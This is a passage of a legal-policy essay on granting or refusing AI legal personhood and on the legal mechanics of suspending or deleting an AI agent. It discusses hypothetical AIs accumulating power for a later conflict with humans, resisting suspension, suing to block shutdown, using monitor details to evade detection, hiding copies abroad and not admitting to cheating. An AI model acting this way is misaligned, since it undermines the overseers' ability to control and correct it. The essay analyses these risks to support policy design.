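Salib and Goldstein also argue that an AI could benefit from hiring humans even if it did every job better than they did. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour might pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that the lawyer could finish in half an hour, because the lawyer can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of advanced chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for its own work.

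Whether wider rights would give an AI reason to obey the law depends on what the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a reason to take it from humans. They suggest that a more powerful AI might solve the shortage by building fusion reactors, but a legislature could hardly rely on that.

### Property that pays for a later attack

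An AI could also trade peacefully until it had enough money and computing power to win a conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would have attacked anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. They accept that the delay could make the conflict worse, but only if the AI used its rights to become so powerful that it neither feared nor needed humans.

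To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence, and it might have to record how it used its computing power. Because a breach might cause no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how far it helped the AI become uncontrollable. Humans could also build defences, such as an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced chips, so that an AI that won a war would lose something it badly needed.

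These duties are sensible, and an AI with property would have something to lose by breaching them. The claim that rights would merely delay a conflict is weaker, because it assumes that conflict is almost certain without them. If humans could have controlled the AI without granting it rights, its new wealth is an additional danger. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI that needs only money to become a threat was never really weak, since it could already persuade people to help it or copy itself across the internet. This answer depends partly on how "weak" is defined, and it does not help a legislature tell which kind of AI it is dealing with.

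They also expect that humans would unite to take the rights back after a frightening attack. This might reassure humans, but it would worry a well-behaved AI, which could lose its rights because of what another AI did. The model leaves out this problem because it treats all AIs as a single player.

### Lawful acts outside the purpose

Even if the incentive to obey the law worked perfectly, it would not confine an AI to the freight business. Salib and Goldstein want AIs to pursue their own goals peacefully through trade, and the rights they propose are not limited to a single purpose. An AI with secure property rights would have more reason to lease every cold store in a port, because doing so could be both lawful and profitable.

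Valuable rights could still help enforce a purpose limit that the legislature had written as a duty. For example, a freight AI might be able to make $50,000 by trading currencies, with a one-in-ten chance that the regulator would notice. If the penalty were the loss of its $200,000 in savings, the expected cost would be $20,000, and the AI would make the trades. If it would also lose future business worth $1 million to it, the expected cost would be $120,000, and it would not make them. But the future business would be worth that much only if the AI could spend the income on its own goals, which a strict purpose limit would forbid.

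## Suspending an AI or withdrawing its legal status

If a freight AI lost its legal rights, it could no longer own money or sign contracts, but its software might keep running until someone separately stopped it. Freezing the AI's assets, dissolving its company and deleting the system are also separate acts, and the same official may not have the authority to order all of them.

### Four ways to stop an AI

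Suppose the agent that runs a freight company starts probing a port's control systems, and a regulator wants to stop it.

| Act | Who can order it | Speed | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the software | The owner, whoever runs the computers, a regulator with power under a statute, or a court | Seconds for the operator, hours or days for a court | The company, its money, its contracts and saved copies of the agent |
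| Freezing the assets | A court, usually at the request of a regulator or creditor | Sometimes within a day, without warning the holder | The running software and any money the order does not reach |
| Dissolving the company | The owner, or a court at the request of the attorney general | Months or years if the company fights | The software, which the owner can put in charge of another company |
| Deleting the system | The owner, or occasionally a regulator or court | Minutes once everyone agrees | The company, its debts and copies that other people hold |

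A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate, irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. A regulator seeking to suspend an AI agent might name the cloud company that hosts it, because the company can switch the agent off without the agent's cooperation.

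English courts can freeze a defendant's assets worldwide before a trial. US federal courts generally cannot do so for an ordinary creditor who only wants damages, but they can for a regulator suing over fraud. A freeze would stop an AI agent from renting more servers, but the agent could keep using any it had already paid for.

Regulators have required companies to delete AI models. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had built from users' pictures. Everalbum owned those models, so nobody had to consider whether the models had a right to exist.

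If the AI itself is the legal person, the regulator should stop the software and freeze the money before anyone withdraws the AI's status. Ending the status first could leave a program running with no owner and no legal person for a court to address. The statute would also have to name a new owner for the AI's property, including the software. English law does this for companies by passing anything a dissolved company still owns to the Crown.

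### How states kept charters revocable

American states learned in 1819 that they could not always change a legal person after creating it. The British Crown had granted Dartmouth College in New Hampshire a charter in 1769. In 1816 the state legislature tried to turn the college into a public university by adding trustees and giving state officials a say in appointing them. The original trustees sued. In *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, the US Supreme Court held that the charter was a contract. The Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts, so New Hampshire could not alter the charter without the college's consent.

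Justice Joseph Story agreed with the result but wrote that a legislature could alter a charter only if it had reserved the power to do so when it granted the charter. States quickly began reserving this power, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. A state could do so through a general law that applied to every charter it granted afterwards.

According to the notes in Chan Robles' *Constitution of the USA*, the specific terms of a later charter can override a reservation of power in an ordinary statute, but not one in the state's constitution. For example, a legislature that wanted to attract a large AI business might promise it legal status for fifty years. If the state had reserved its power only by statute, that promise could bind later legislatures.

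Revoking a charter also does not let the state take the company's property. Massachusetts repealed the charter of a Boston freight railway in the 1870s, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal because the state had reserved the power. But the Court said shareholders and creditors kept their rights in the property the railway had lawfully acquired.

An attorney general can act without a new law, but has to persuade a court that the company has abused its powers. In 1890 New York's highest court dissolved the North River Sugar Refining Company for joining a trust that controlled most American sugar refining. The trust reorganised as a New Jersey company the next year and carried on. An AI-run business could do the same much more easily unless the court's order also covered its owner and software.

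Judges are also reluctant to dissolve a company that does some legitimate business. New York's attorney general sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association in August 2020. A judge rejected the request to dissolve it in March 2022, but other claims against the association and some of its executives continued. Dissolution is therefore a poor way to deal with an agent that is probing a port today, and the immediate suspension in Delaware's draft would be much more useful.

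### The fear that rights would obstruct shutdown

Some prominent people in AI fear that once a system has rights, nobody will be able to switch it off lawfully. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and his student Eric Elmoznino made this argument in the journal *Science* in 2025. The essay *On Bengio and Elmoznino's "Illusions of AI consciousness"* quotes their warning that a legal right to survival could leave little "room to maneuver" for shutting down a dangerous system. Bengio and Elmoznino compare the problem to nuclear disarmament, which is already hard even though nobody thinks bombs have a right to be kept in working order.

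Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, is more worried about politics. In an article in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), he predicted that if AI systems convinced people that AI had a right not to be switched off, those people would lobby to protect the systems. In September 2026 he wrote that sharing rights with AI would make containing it "even harder" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The "Save 4o" campaign gives Suleyman's prediction some support. Some users argued that OpenAI had violated an older model's rights by replacing it (Brakel, 2026, *Should AIs be people too?*). The model had no legal rights, so refusing to grant any would not prevent such campaigns. But if a statute did grant AIs rights, campaigners could also go to court.

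Yuval Noah Harari objects mainly to companies with no humans in charge. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, which Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) transcribes, he said that AIs would soon be able to manage bank accounts, file lawsuits and run corporations without executives, shareholders or trustees. In HitRecord's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?*, a presenter reads out a written statement in which he repeats the point about the lack of human supervision. His objection suggests a practical obstacle to shutting down such a company, since an official trying to stop it would have no human manager to contact. It is not an argument that rights would make shutdown illegal.

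Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said at Davos in January 2026 that giving robots rights and then building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would be the stupidest thing humanity had ever done (cited in Alexander and Simon). He also coordinated *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which demands that human operators be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly and that nobody design systems to resist shutdown. A state could impose both requirements on an AI that had rights, but that would not settle whether an official could lawfully shut it down.

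### Why a suspension is easier to justify than a deletion

In October 2026 Alexander and Simon answered these fears by arguing that the law could require an off-switch even in an AI with full legal personhood. They do not recommend building such an AI or giving rights to today's systems. They describe their proposal as a plan B in case a ban fails.

Dissolving an AI-run company would not stop the software. But a company has no right to life, so a statute could require an off-switch for its AI agent as a condition of registration. Alexander and Simon think such companies present no difficulty because the state can dissolve them, so they concentrate on the hardest case, an AI that the law recognises as a natural person. They assume that it would have a fundamental right to continue existing.

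Courts often have to balance one person's rights against another's. They ask whether a restriction has a legitimate aim, such as protecting someone else, and whether a milder restriction would achieve it. In 2004, for example, the European Court of Human Rights put Princess Caroline of Monaco's privacy ahead of the press's freedom to publish pictures of her private life, because the pictures had little value to public debate. In a dispute over an off-switch, a court would weigh the AI's rights against people's rights to life and security, which states have a duty to protect.

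Deleting the AI would destroy its right to exist, but Alexander and Simon argue that suspending it would not, as long as somebody saved its current state and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A suspension would restrict only its liberty, and the law already restricts human liberty for public safety through quarantine and involuntary hospitalization. Since a court must prefer the mildest measure that works, it could approve a suspension in many cases where it would refuse a deletion.

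A suspension would also harm an AI less than detention harms a human, because a suspended AI experiences nothing, whereas a prisoner suffers and grows older. Storing the AI need not be prohibitively expensive. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists.

A suspended system can lose future opportunities, although Alexander and Simon write that it does not surrender them. An agent whose goal was to ship the summer's fish catch would have nothing left to ship if a regulator restarted it in November. Such an agent might resist suspension almost as hard as deletion. A legal promise to restart an agent would give it a reason to cooperate only if it could still achieve its goals after the restart.

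Under the proposed procedure, an AI without legal personhood would monitor the AI persons and pause any that showed published signs of danger. AI persons would also promise to report dangerous tendencies in themselves. That promise deserves little weight on present evidence, because most of the models that AISI caught cheating would not admit it.

A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. The suspended AI could not speak for itself, so a representative it had chosen in advance would argue for it. If the board kept the AI suspended, the government would have to justify the decision again at regular intervals, perhaps by showing that no new technique could make the AI safe. Without these reviews, a suspension might never end, and would effectively be a deletion. If the AI had already done serious harm, it would get a trial with a higher burden of proof, and the punishment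 could include deletion in places that allow the death penalty.

Alexander and Simon expect the most controversy over suspending an AI for what it might do. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence to commit someone to a mental hospital indefinitely. A risk score from a monitor might not meet that standard, though it could more easily justify a pause of a few days.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is less optimistic, arguing in *Debatable AI Persons* that even partial legal protections would "hobble" shutdown, testing, confinement and involuntary modification. Alexander and Simon have a good answer on shutdown, because they would hold the hearing after the pause, so it wouldn't cause a delay. Their answer on modification is weaker. They suggest retraining a dangerous AI, much as a court might order psychiatric treatment, but if retraining replaces the AI's goals, it is debatable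 whether it is still the same AI that the regulator suspended.

### Suspending first and holding the hearing later

The US Constitution bars the government from taking a person's life, liberty or property without due process. Companies already count as persons when their property is at stake. An AI-run company could therefore demand due process if a regulator shut down its business, even if it had only the narrowest set of rights.

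The leading case on how much process someone is due is Mathews v. Eldridge (1976). The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing written medical evidence, and he argued that it owed him a hearing first. The Supreme Court disagreed. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would reduce it;
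- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

In Mathews v. Eldridge, Eldridge lost partly because he could still get a full hearing later and would receive back pay if he won. Alexander and Simon would apply a similar balancing test to AI, though they note that Mathews concerned an administrative decision and that criminal cases follow different rules.

Suppose a monitor reports that the freight agent is probing the port, and that nine out of ten such reports are false alarms. Suspension costs the company $50,000 a day. If the report is true, waiting three days for a hearing would let the agent do $20 million of damage.

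The private interest is $150,000 over the three days. The risk of a mistake is 90%, so the expected cost of wrongly suspending the company is $135,000. Waiting carries a 10% chance of losing $20 million, an expected cost of $2 million. The regulator should therefore suspend the agent first, even though the report is probably wrong. A second, independent monitor would be a worthwhile safeguard if it could check the report within minutes.

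The answer changes if the hearing is slow, because the expected cost of a mistaken suspension grows by $45,000 a day and passes $2 million after about 44 days. It also changes if less is at stake. If the report concerned a forbidden currency trade that might lose $100,000, the expected cost of waiting would be only $10,000, and the regulator should hold the hearing first. Judges' decisions have followed a similar pattern, though judges do not usually do this arithmetic.

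In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago's inspectors to seize and destroy poultry they judged rotten in a cold store without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the meat had been sound. In 1979 it considered the case of a racehorse trainer whom New York had suspended for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but held that New York's law violated due process because it did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. He might have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

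Deletion would be much harder to justify under the Mathews factors. A regulator that suspends an innocent company can restart its agent and pay for the lost business, much as the government could have paid Eldridge his missing benefits. But it cannot reverse the mistaken deletion of the only copy of an AI with a right to exist. The poultry case is a poor precedent for deletion because money could fully compensate the owner of the chickens.

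### An AI that can hire lawyers

The freight company would probably ask a judge for an injunction ordering the regulator to lift the suspension. A US court would consider whether the company was likely to win its case and whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair. The court would also weigh that harm against the harm to the other side, and consider the public interest. The company would argue that its customers were leaving. With a port at risk, a judge would be likely to side with the regulator at first, but might lose patience if weeks passed without a hearing.

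A lawsuit filed *before* the suspension would be more dangerous. An agent that received a letter from the regulator could have lawyers in court the same day, asking the judge to forbid any suspension until after a trial. Its lawyers could also demand details of how the monitor worked to challenge its accuracy, and those details would help the agent avoid detection. Brakel expects AI systems with rights to sue over even modest safeguards, such as a requirement to label AI-generated content, and thinks some of them might win.

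An agent could not instruct anyone while suspended, but it could pay a law firm beforehand to sue if it ever stopped responding. Delaware's draft would make that harder by letting only the owner decide to sue in the company's name.

The legislature could prevent most of the delay by making an emergency suspension take effect at once and stay in force while a court considers it. In return, the company would get a hearing within perhaps 72 hours, and the judge could examine the monitor's methods in private. But the legislature could not rule out every constitutional claim. If the agent also published shipping news, for example, its lawyers could argue that the suspension blocked speech before it was published, which American courts rarely allow.

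If an AI had no rights, its owner could still hire the same lawyers and make nearly all the same arguments, because the owner has property and a right to speak. Personhood would add a second party that might keep fighting after the owner had given up. A human owner facing a large damages claim may decide to settle and switch off the AI, but an AI person that wanted to keep running would have no reason to agree.

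### What an order may fail to reach

Even if the regulator wins and the cloud company stops the agent in Virginia, a copy may already be running in Singapore. The regulator would need help from the host or the local courts to stop that copy. If the developer has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can start another. These problems exist whether or not the AI has rights.

Granting an AI rights could make its copies harder to stop, because a court would have to decide whether a copy was the same person. If each copy of an ordinary model counted as a separate person, an order against the first might not cover the second. If the model were only property, a court could order its owner to stop every copy under the owner's control. Alexander and Simon think identity would be easier to certify for a robot that holds all of its own memory and that nobody can back up. The saved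 copy of a suspended AI would also need guarding, since a thief could restart it. Deleting the saved copy would remove that risk but would not stop a copy running in Singapore.

Courts also struggle to reach money abroad when it belongs to a human, but they can jail the human. A Pennsylvania lawyer, H. Beatty Chadwick, spent 14 years in jail for contempt of court because he would not hand over about $2.5 million that a judge believed he had hidden overseas, but even that did not produce the money. Granting an AI its own property makes this problem worse, because an AI person with no owner could not be jailed, and if it held cryptocurrency, there might be no bank for a court to order to turn over the funds.

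A regulator can hesitate to suspend an AI because customers depend on it. If the freight company carried most of an island's food and medicine, stopping its agent might do more harm than the breach, even if the agent were ordinary software. US bank regulators face a comparable problem when a bank fails. They close it, often on a Friday, and have another bank or a temporary one serve its customers from Monday. A regulator could require a large AI-run company to keep a human team or a different model ready to take over. That would be expensive, and it would work only if the replacement practised running the company.

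The last problem is harm that happens before anyone can act. On 1 August 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The firm lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. The software had no rights and no court was involved, but staff still could not find the fault in time to stop it. US regulators later fined Knight $12 million for lacking adequate automatic controls, including ones that could have blocked the orders before they reached the market. A legislature could require every AI-run company to have similar controls and allow them to block orders without a hearing.

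## Refusing AI legal personhood altogether

A legislature that doubts it could stop an AI person in time can decline to create one. This is the simplest limit, because nobody has to draft a purpose clause or decide whether a fuel contract is incidental to freight. Four US states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, but none expressly prohibits putting an AI in charge of an ordinary company, which already has nearly all the rights a freight AI would use.

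### What the states have enacted

Published counts of these laws range from two to four. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) counted Idaho and Utah. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* added North Dakota, and *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) added Tennessee. The count depends partly on what qualifies as a ban, because Idaho and Utah forbid AI personhood, while North Dakota and Tennessee only define the word "person".

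Idaho was the first state to deny AI legal personhood. Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022) passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5. AI was hardly the main concern. Liebman recounts that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) is two sentences long. It denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho already recognised.

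Utah's law is more thorough. The Utah Code bars any "governmental entity", including the courts and the Legislature, from granting legal personhood to an AI or recognising it in one. Legal personhood here covers a company's rights and obligations as well as a human being's, so the law also rules out a limited, company-style status. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the chimpanzee cases, asked a court in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) to declare the law vague and unconstitutional.

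North Dakota's legislators also considered an outright ban. An early draft would have denied personhood to AI and even to corporations, though existing companies would have kept their status. The version that passed, *House Bill No. 1361* (2023), only added a sentence excluding AI from the state code's general definition of "person". That definition doesn't apply where a statute defines the word differently, so a later statute could create an AI person without repealing anything.

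Tennessee did much the same in April 2026, by votes of 93 to 2 and 26 to 6, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The sponsors expressed concern about AI chief executives in their announcement, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House Republicans, 2026). The new definition of "person" excludes algorithms, software and machines but does not mention company management. It might still prevent an AI from formally becoming a manager wherever company law requires the manager to be a "person".

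The other 2026 bills fared worse. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2 and the bill reached the Senate, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* lists it as dead from 14 May. Missouri's Senate passed a bill on 6 May, but a House committee voted against it six days later. A similar House bill cleared its committee by 9 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *MO HB1746*, but never reached a floor vote. Ungovr, an unofficial tracker of state law, attributes the failure of Missouri's AI bills partly to fears of losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money.

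| State | Status | Effect on AI personhood | Express ban on owning property and managing companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since July 2022 | Forbids anyone to grant it | Neither |
| North Dakota | Enacted in 2023 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | Neither |
| Utah | In force since May 2024 | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise it | Neither |
| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Leaves AI out of the definition of "person" | Neither |
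| Oklahoma | Died in May 2026 | Would have forbidden it | Neither |
| Ohio | In a House committee in August 2026 | Would forbid it | Both |
| Missouri | House and Senate bills died in May 2026 | Would have forbidden it | Both, in the committee versions |

The property ban adds little, because something that is not a legal person cannot own property anyway. The management ban matters more. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in a company. The bill does not settle what would happen to contracts that the AI had already signed. A supplier could probably rely on apparent authority if the company's owners had let the AI trade, but might have to sue to establish this.

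### The case for refusal

Supporters mostly argue that refusing AI legal personhood keeps humans responsible. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told SAN that companies should not be able to shift responsibility for accidents "onto the AI". Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that if programs were legal persons, their builders might deny responsibility for what the programs did. Air Canada made a similar argument about its chatbot, though no statute supported it.

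Refusal prevents that defence, but it does not make anyone liable who wasn't already. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a summary of a report on the bills, makes this point and adds that the law already has ways to hold several parties responsible. A legislature that wants more accountability has to provide for it separately, as Ohio's bill does by making an AI's owner or user responsible for harm the AI causes directly or indirectly.

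Although it had "Responsibility" in its title, the Missouri House of Representatives' *House Bill Nos. 1746 & 1769* would have protected developers and deployers that followed approved risk-management standards from punitive damages and criminal liability, even for gross negligence. Bos (2026), writing for the technology trade group NetChoice in *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, still objected to the Senate version's "untenable regulatory and liability regime".

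A better argument for refusal is that it leaves no limited set of rights for courts or lobbyists to expand. If an AI has no right to own property, a court cannot reason from that right to a right to spend money on elections. A lobbyist also has no statute in which to change "sea freight" to "logistics and related finance." However, an AI's owner can still form a company, and the company already has a right to spend money on elections.

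### Whether the bans are premature

Heather Alexander, who also co-wrote the off-switch proposal, and Lucius Caviola do not want legal personhood for today's language models. But they object to a broad ban on AI personhood because it closes off options before anyone knows which ones will be useful. An advanced agent might cause harm that no court could trace to a particular human's negligence. Like Salib and Goldstein, Alexander and Caviola think an agent that owned property might have a reason to obey the law.

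A legislature could make whoever deploys an AI agent liable without proof of fault, so the difficulty of proving negligence is a weaker reason to grant AI personhood than it seems. Victims could then recover damages if the deployer can be found and has money. This would not help the victims of an agent that pays for its own servers after its owner has died, and neither would a ban on personhood.

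Alexander and Caviola concede that an AI could use property and contracts to accumulate power. They would prefer narrower bans, such as on AI voting or AI access to bank accounts, along with small trials of different kinds of legal status. A ban on bank accounts would severely limit a freight company, and it would be much easier to check than a purpose clause.

Rost (2026), in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, objects that none of the laws or bills he reviewed has an expiry date or requires anyone to review the science, although several declare that AI is not conscious. He cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI would have some form of inner experience within ten years. Rost would let a ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renewed it, or at least require them to reconsider it if a body such as the US National Academies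 reported a material change in the evidence.

Supporters can answer that a legislature can repeal a ban at any time. This is true even in Utah, where the law names the Legislature among the bodies it restrains, because one legislature cannot bind the next with an ordinary statute. Repealing a ban is also easier than revoking an AI's rights, because repeal takes nothing away from anyone, whereas a state that revokes rights has to deal with the AI's creditors and customers, and probably with a legal challenge.

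Still, a legislature that can repeal a law may never do so. Rost's example is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using its funding to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence fell by 96 percent and stayed low for 24 years, even though the amendment did not ban such research. Rost admits that the comparison is loose, because the AI laws do not restrict research money. An expiry date also has a drawback, because AI companies would know exactly when to lobby.

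### A company with no members

In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how an AI might get the practical use of legal rights without any new law. Turner (2019), in *Robot Rules*, summarises the idea as de facto personhood through an LLC that has no members and owns the AI. It takes four steps:

1. A founder registers an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides.
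3. The founder transfers the AI system and some money to the company.
4. The founder resigns, and nobody takes the founder's place.

If this works, the company keeps its legal rights, and its internal rules make the AI's decisions count as the company's. A Utah court could enforce the company's contracts without recognising an AI as a legal person. North Dakota's definition of "person" excludes AI but includes organisations, among them LLCs, according to the code's text on Counsel Stack.

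Most of the objections concern the founder's resignation. The model LLC act that many states have adopted dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that an operating agreement can change, because it is not on the act's list of rules that agreements cannot change. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined New York's statute in 2017, advised against relying on this argument. A judge might well doubt that legislators who provided for memberless companies to be dissolved meant to let them continue indefinitely. An operating agreement is also an agreement among members, so once they have all left, nobody remains to enforce it, or to amend it when the AI fails in a way the founder did not foresee.

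In states that require an LLC to have a member, the founder could try forming two LLCs and making each the other's only member. A legislature could block both schemes by dissolving any company without a human in its chain of ownership, though it would need exceptions because, as Turner points out, a trust that benefits animals can ultimately own a company. A more immediate obstacle is that US banks generally have to identify an individual who controls a company before they open its first account.

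A founder can get nearly the same result much more easily by staying on as the member, letting the AI decide everything and never reading its reports. The company's ownership would look normal to any bank or judge. Linda Halsey argued in 2024 that Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies operated through AI, as Liebman notes. One could equally conclude that Idaho should extend the ban to management, as Ohio's bill would.

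### Moving to a friendlier jurisdiction

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took Bayern's idea further in 2018 and found it alarming. LoPucki argued that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to punish helps most. A registered company would also give an algorithm an identity, so people could deal with it without learning that no human was in charge.

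LoPucki doubted that any one government could prevent this. Governments compete for the fees that company registrations bring in, and a company that dislikes its home state's rules can move, as the sugar trust did when it left New York for New Jersey. Officials also often do not know who controls the companies they register. A 2021 US law required most small companies to report who owns or controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

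Delaware's draft is mixed evidence for this theory. The state hopes to earn revenue from AI-run companies, as LoPucki would expect, but the draft requires an owner and minimum capital, which makes it stricter than ordinary LLC law. The warning about crime also needs qualifying, because criminals can already hide behind a shell company by paying someone to pose as its owner, and a company with a fake owner is easier to explain to a bank than one with no members.

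Suppose Ohio passes its bill, and a founder forms a freight LLC in another state whose law lets an AI manage it. American courts normally apply the law of the place of formation to a company's internal affairs, meaning the relations among the company, its owners and its managers. The US Supreme Court explained in Edgar v MITE Corporation (1982) that a company might otherwise face conflicting demands from different states. Who may manage a company is clearly an internal affair, so an Ohio court would probably apply the other state's law and find the AI's appointment valid.

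Ohio's legislators could try to prevent this by stating that the management ban covers every company that trades in Ohio. The bill refers to "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" but does not mention companies formed elsewhere. Even with a clear statement, the founder would argue that Ohio was unconstitutionally regulating another state's companies.

If another state made an AI itself a legal person, a Utah resident whom it injured might have to sue elsewhere, because Utah's ban would stop the state's courts from recognising the AI as either a claimant or a defendant. The AI could still win a judgment in its home state and seek to enforce it in Utah, because the US Constitution requires states to honour each other's court judgments. In 1908 the Supreme Court made Mississippi enforce a Missouri judgment based on a cotton futures gamble that was illegal in Mississippi.

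Courts outside the United States have also recognised legal persons that their own law would not have created. Turner cites a 1991 case in which the English Court of Appeal let a ruined Hindu temple claim a stolen statue because the temple was a legal person in India. He also cites a 2002 ruling in which the European Union's highest court required Germany to let a Dutch company sue there, although the German courts thought the company had moved its headquarters to Germany and should have reincorporated under German law. An EU country that refused to recognise another member's AI-run companies would have to rely on a public policy exception, which the courts have read narrowly.

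A state has much more freedom to regulate what a company does within its borders. Hoel and Aguirre's recommendations would help here because they go beyond denying rights to include human control of AI systems, registration, and decisions that people can read. Ohio could apply all three to any freight company that used its ports, wherever the company was formed, by requiring it to register its AI agent, name a human with the power to stop the agent, and keep records that an inspector could follow.

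If companies answered truthfully, registration would also address LoPucki's worry that officials cannot tell which companies an algorithm controls. Companies could more easily meet the other two requirements without serving their purpose. A company could name someone who never intervened, and an agent could write a clear explanation that was not its real reason for a decision. Ohio could at least enforce the rules against a freight company by refusing it a berth, but this would not work against a company that traded currencies online from another country and had no need for a berth.
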